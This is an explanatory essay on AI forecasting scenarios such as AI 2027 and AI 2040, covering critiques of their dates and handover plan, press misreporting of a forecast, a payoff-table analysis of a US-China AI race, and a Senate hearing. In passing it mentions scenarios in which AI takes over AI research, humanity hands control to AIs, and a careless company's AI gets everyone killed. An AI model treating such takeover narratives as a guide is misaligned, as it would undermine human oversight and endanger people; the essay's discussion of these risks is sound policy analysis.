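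The clearest case is the ending, in which AI alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and humanity hands over control to them in 2040. This might be meant as the best outcome, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to aim for. The consultant wanted a much slower handover because ordinary people could not understand and consent to such a change within two years. The consultant had also advised the group to remove every date after the agreement. With "2040" in the title, many people will hear only that AI safety advocates want to give AIs control by then, and anyone who proposes a slower course will look extreme.

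A reader suggested in reply that the appendices already discuss which policies are plausible and which are desirable, and that a supplement covers the handover. But few people read supplements. Marking each major event in the main text as "wanted", "accepted" or "expected" would help more readers, and the story would lose little.

The consultant also criticised the authors for accepting too uncritically that AI's abilities would rise steeply, arguing that test scores had soared for years while effects on the world, apart from the companies' revenue, had been underwhelming. Kokotajlo was sympathetic to the other criticisms but not to this one. He answered that he had made more predictions about AI's effects than almost anyone, and had sometimes expected too much and sometimes too little. He also said that using AI to speed up AI research is itself an effect on the world, and probably the most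 important one. Kokotajlo had the stronger case, because the consultant had listed far-reaching scientific breakthroughs among the things that hadn't happened, and OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem within two months.

Other readers doubted that the plan was politically realistic. One thought it required American leaders, by 2028, to see AI as a race to superintelligence that must shape their dealings with China, and found it hard to imagine campaigning politicians thinking this way. The same reader asked why the government wouldn't just take over the AI companies, since that would be legally possible and probably popular. Another thought the plan so unlikely that the authors should have proposed something more modest.

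A plan with a low chance of success can still be worth pursuing. If Plan A has a 3% chance and would prevent a catastrophe entirely, while a modest plan has a 30% chance and would reduce the risk by 5%, Plan A reduces the risk twice as much on average (3% against 1.5%). Whether the plan's parts are useful separately matters more than its overall odds. Both of the measures that Kokotajlo put to the Senate would be steps toward the plan and neither requires China's agreement, whereas a verification treaty that only one country had joined would be worth much less.

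The plan's dates are its weakest part. In July, its authors assumed that the world had until 2030. By November, they expected AI to take over AI research during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. If they are right, leaders who came to support the plan in 2028 would be negotiating after AI had already taken over AI research.

### When readers take a scenario for a prediction

In January 2026 several newspapers confused the most likely year with a median and reported that *AI 2027* had put back its date. The Guardian's headline, according to a copy of Daniel Kokotajlo's Wikipedia entry, was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

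The headline also got the event wrong. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had given dates for the automation of coding and for AGI, and everybody dies in only one of the story's two endings. In their correction, they explained that they had never been confident of 2027 and that their forecast had changed less than reported. The forecast soon moved in the opposite direction from the one in the headline, and by August Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was about two years earlier than when the article appeared.

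The AI Futures Project had tried to prevent this six weeks before the article by adding a note to the front page of *AI 2027* that explained the difference. But the same page calls the story a "best guess" and gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal, and *AI 2040* opens by recalling what "we predicted" in *AI 2027*. Journalists were entitled to treat the story as a forecast, but they were wrong to treat the year in its title as the whole forecast. A line under the title giving the dates by which the authors saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance would have been harder to misreport than a note about modes.

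Readers may mistake a theme that appears in every scenario for a finding, when the most likely reason for the agreement is that the authors assumed it. The British office lists several themes that recur across most or all of its five scenarios, including that AI's capabilities will continue to increase, and asks readers not to interpret them as predictions. Capabilities increase in all five because the office built further progress into even its lowest capability score.

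### How a scenario can change events

A published scenario can frighten people into taking precautions, or convince them that they are in a race they need to win.

The consultant also raised the second possibility as an objection to *AI 2040*. The plan aims to defuse a race between the United States and China, so it assumes there will be one. The consultant expected leaders in both countries to worry more about how AI would affect their own hold on power, which would make them cautious. On this view, a story in which the two governments are bound to compete could help cause them to compete. The consultant drew a comparison with John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, whose wife and daughter both believed that he favoured a preemptive nuclear war against the Soviet Union. Von Neumann's logic left out the many practical frictions that helped the United States and the Soviet Union avoid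 that war.

Whether beliefs can start a race depends on what each side stands to gain. In this invented example, the numbers show how good each outcome is for one country:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. A government that puts p at 70% will hold back, but it will race if a persuasive story about Chinese ambitions lowers its estimate to 60%. When China sees this, it has reason to race too, so believing the story helps make it true.

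If the 3 is changed to a 5, a country's best outcome is to race alone. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so stories about the other side's intentions make no difference. Only an agreement that changes the payoffs would help, for example by making cheating easy to detect and penalizing it. Much of the disagreement between *AI 2040* and its critic is about which of these tables is closer to the truth. Verification would help in both cases, since it raises p in the first and lowers the reward for cheating in the second. The harm the critic fears from talk of a race can occur only in the first case.

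Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the American senators who heard Kokotajlo were split over whether slowing AI down would hand China the lead. Either side could cite *AI 2027*, because in it China is only months behind and a careless American company gets everyone killed. Nobody has measured whether readers tend to conclude that the US should slow down or try to stay ahead of China.

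If a scenario prompts precautions, its dates will turn out wrong, and critics can call it a false alarm. If Congress made the companies cut their research computing to 10% and AI research was still not automated by the end of 2028, the delay alone would not show whether the policy had worked or the forecast had been too early from the start. Kokotajlo told the senators they could tell from the trend lines of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI, which will bend downwards if the companies really slow down. A bend soon after the cut would be evidence that the policy had caused the delay, while a line that had flattened a year before the cut would count against the forecast.
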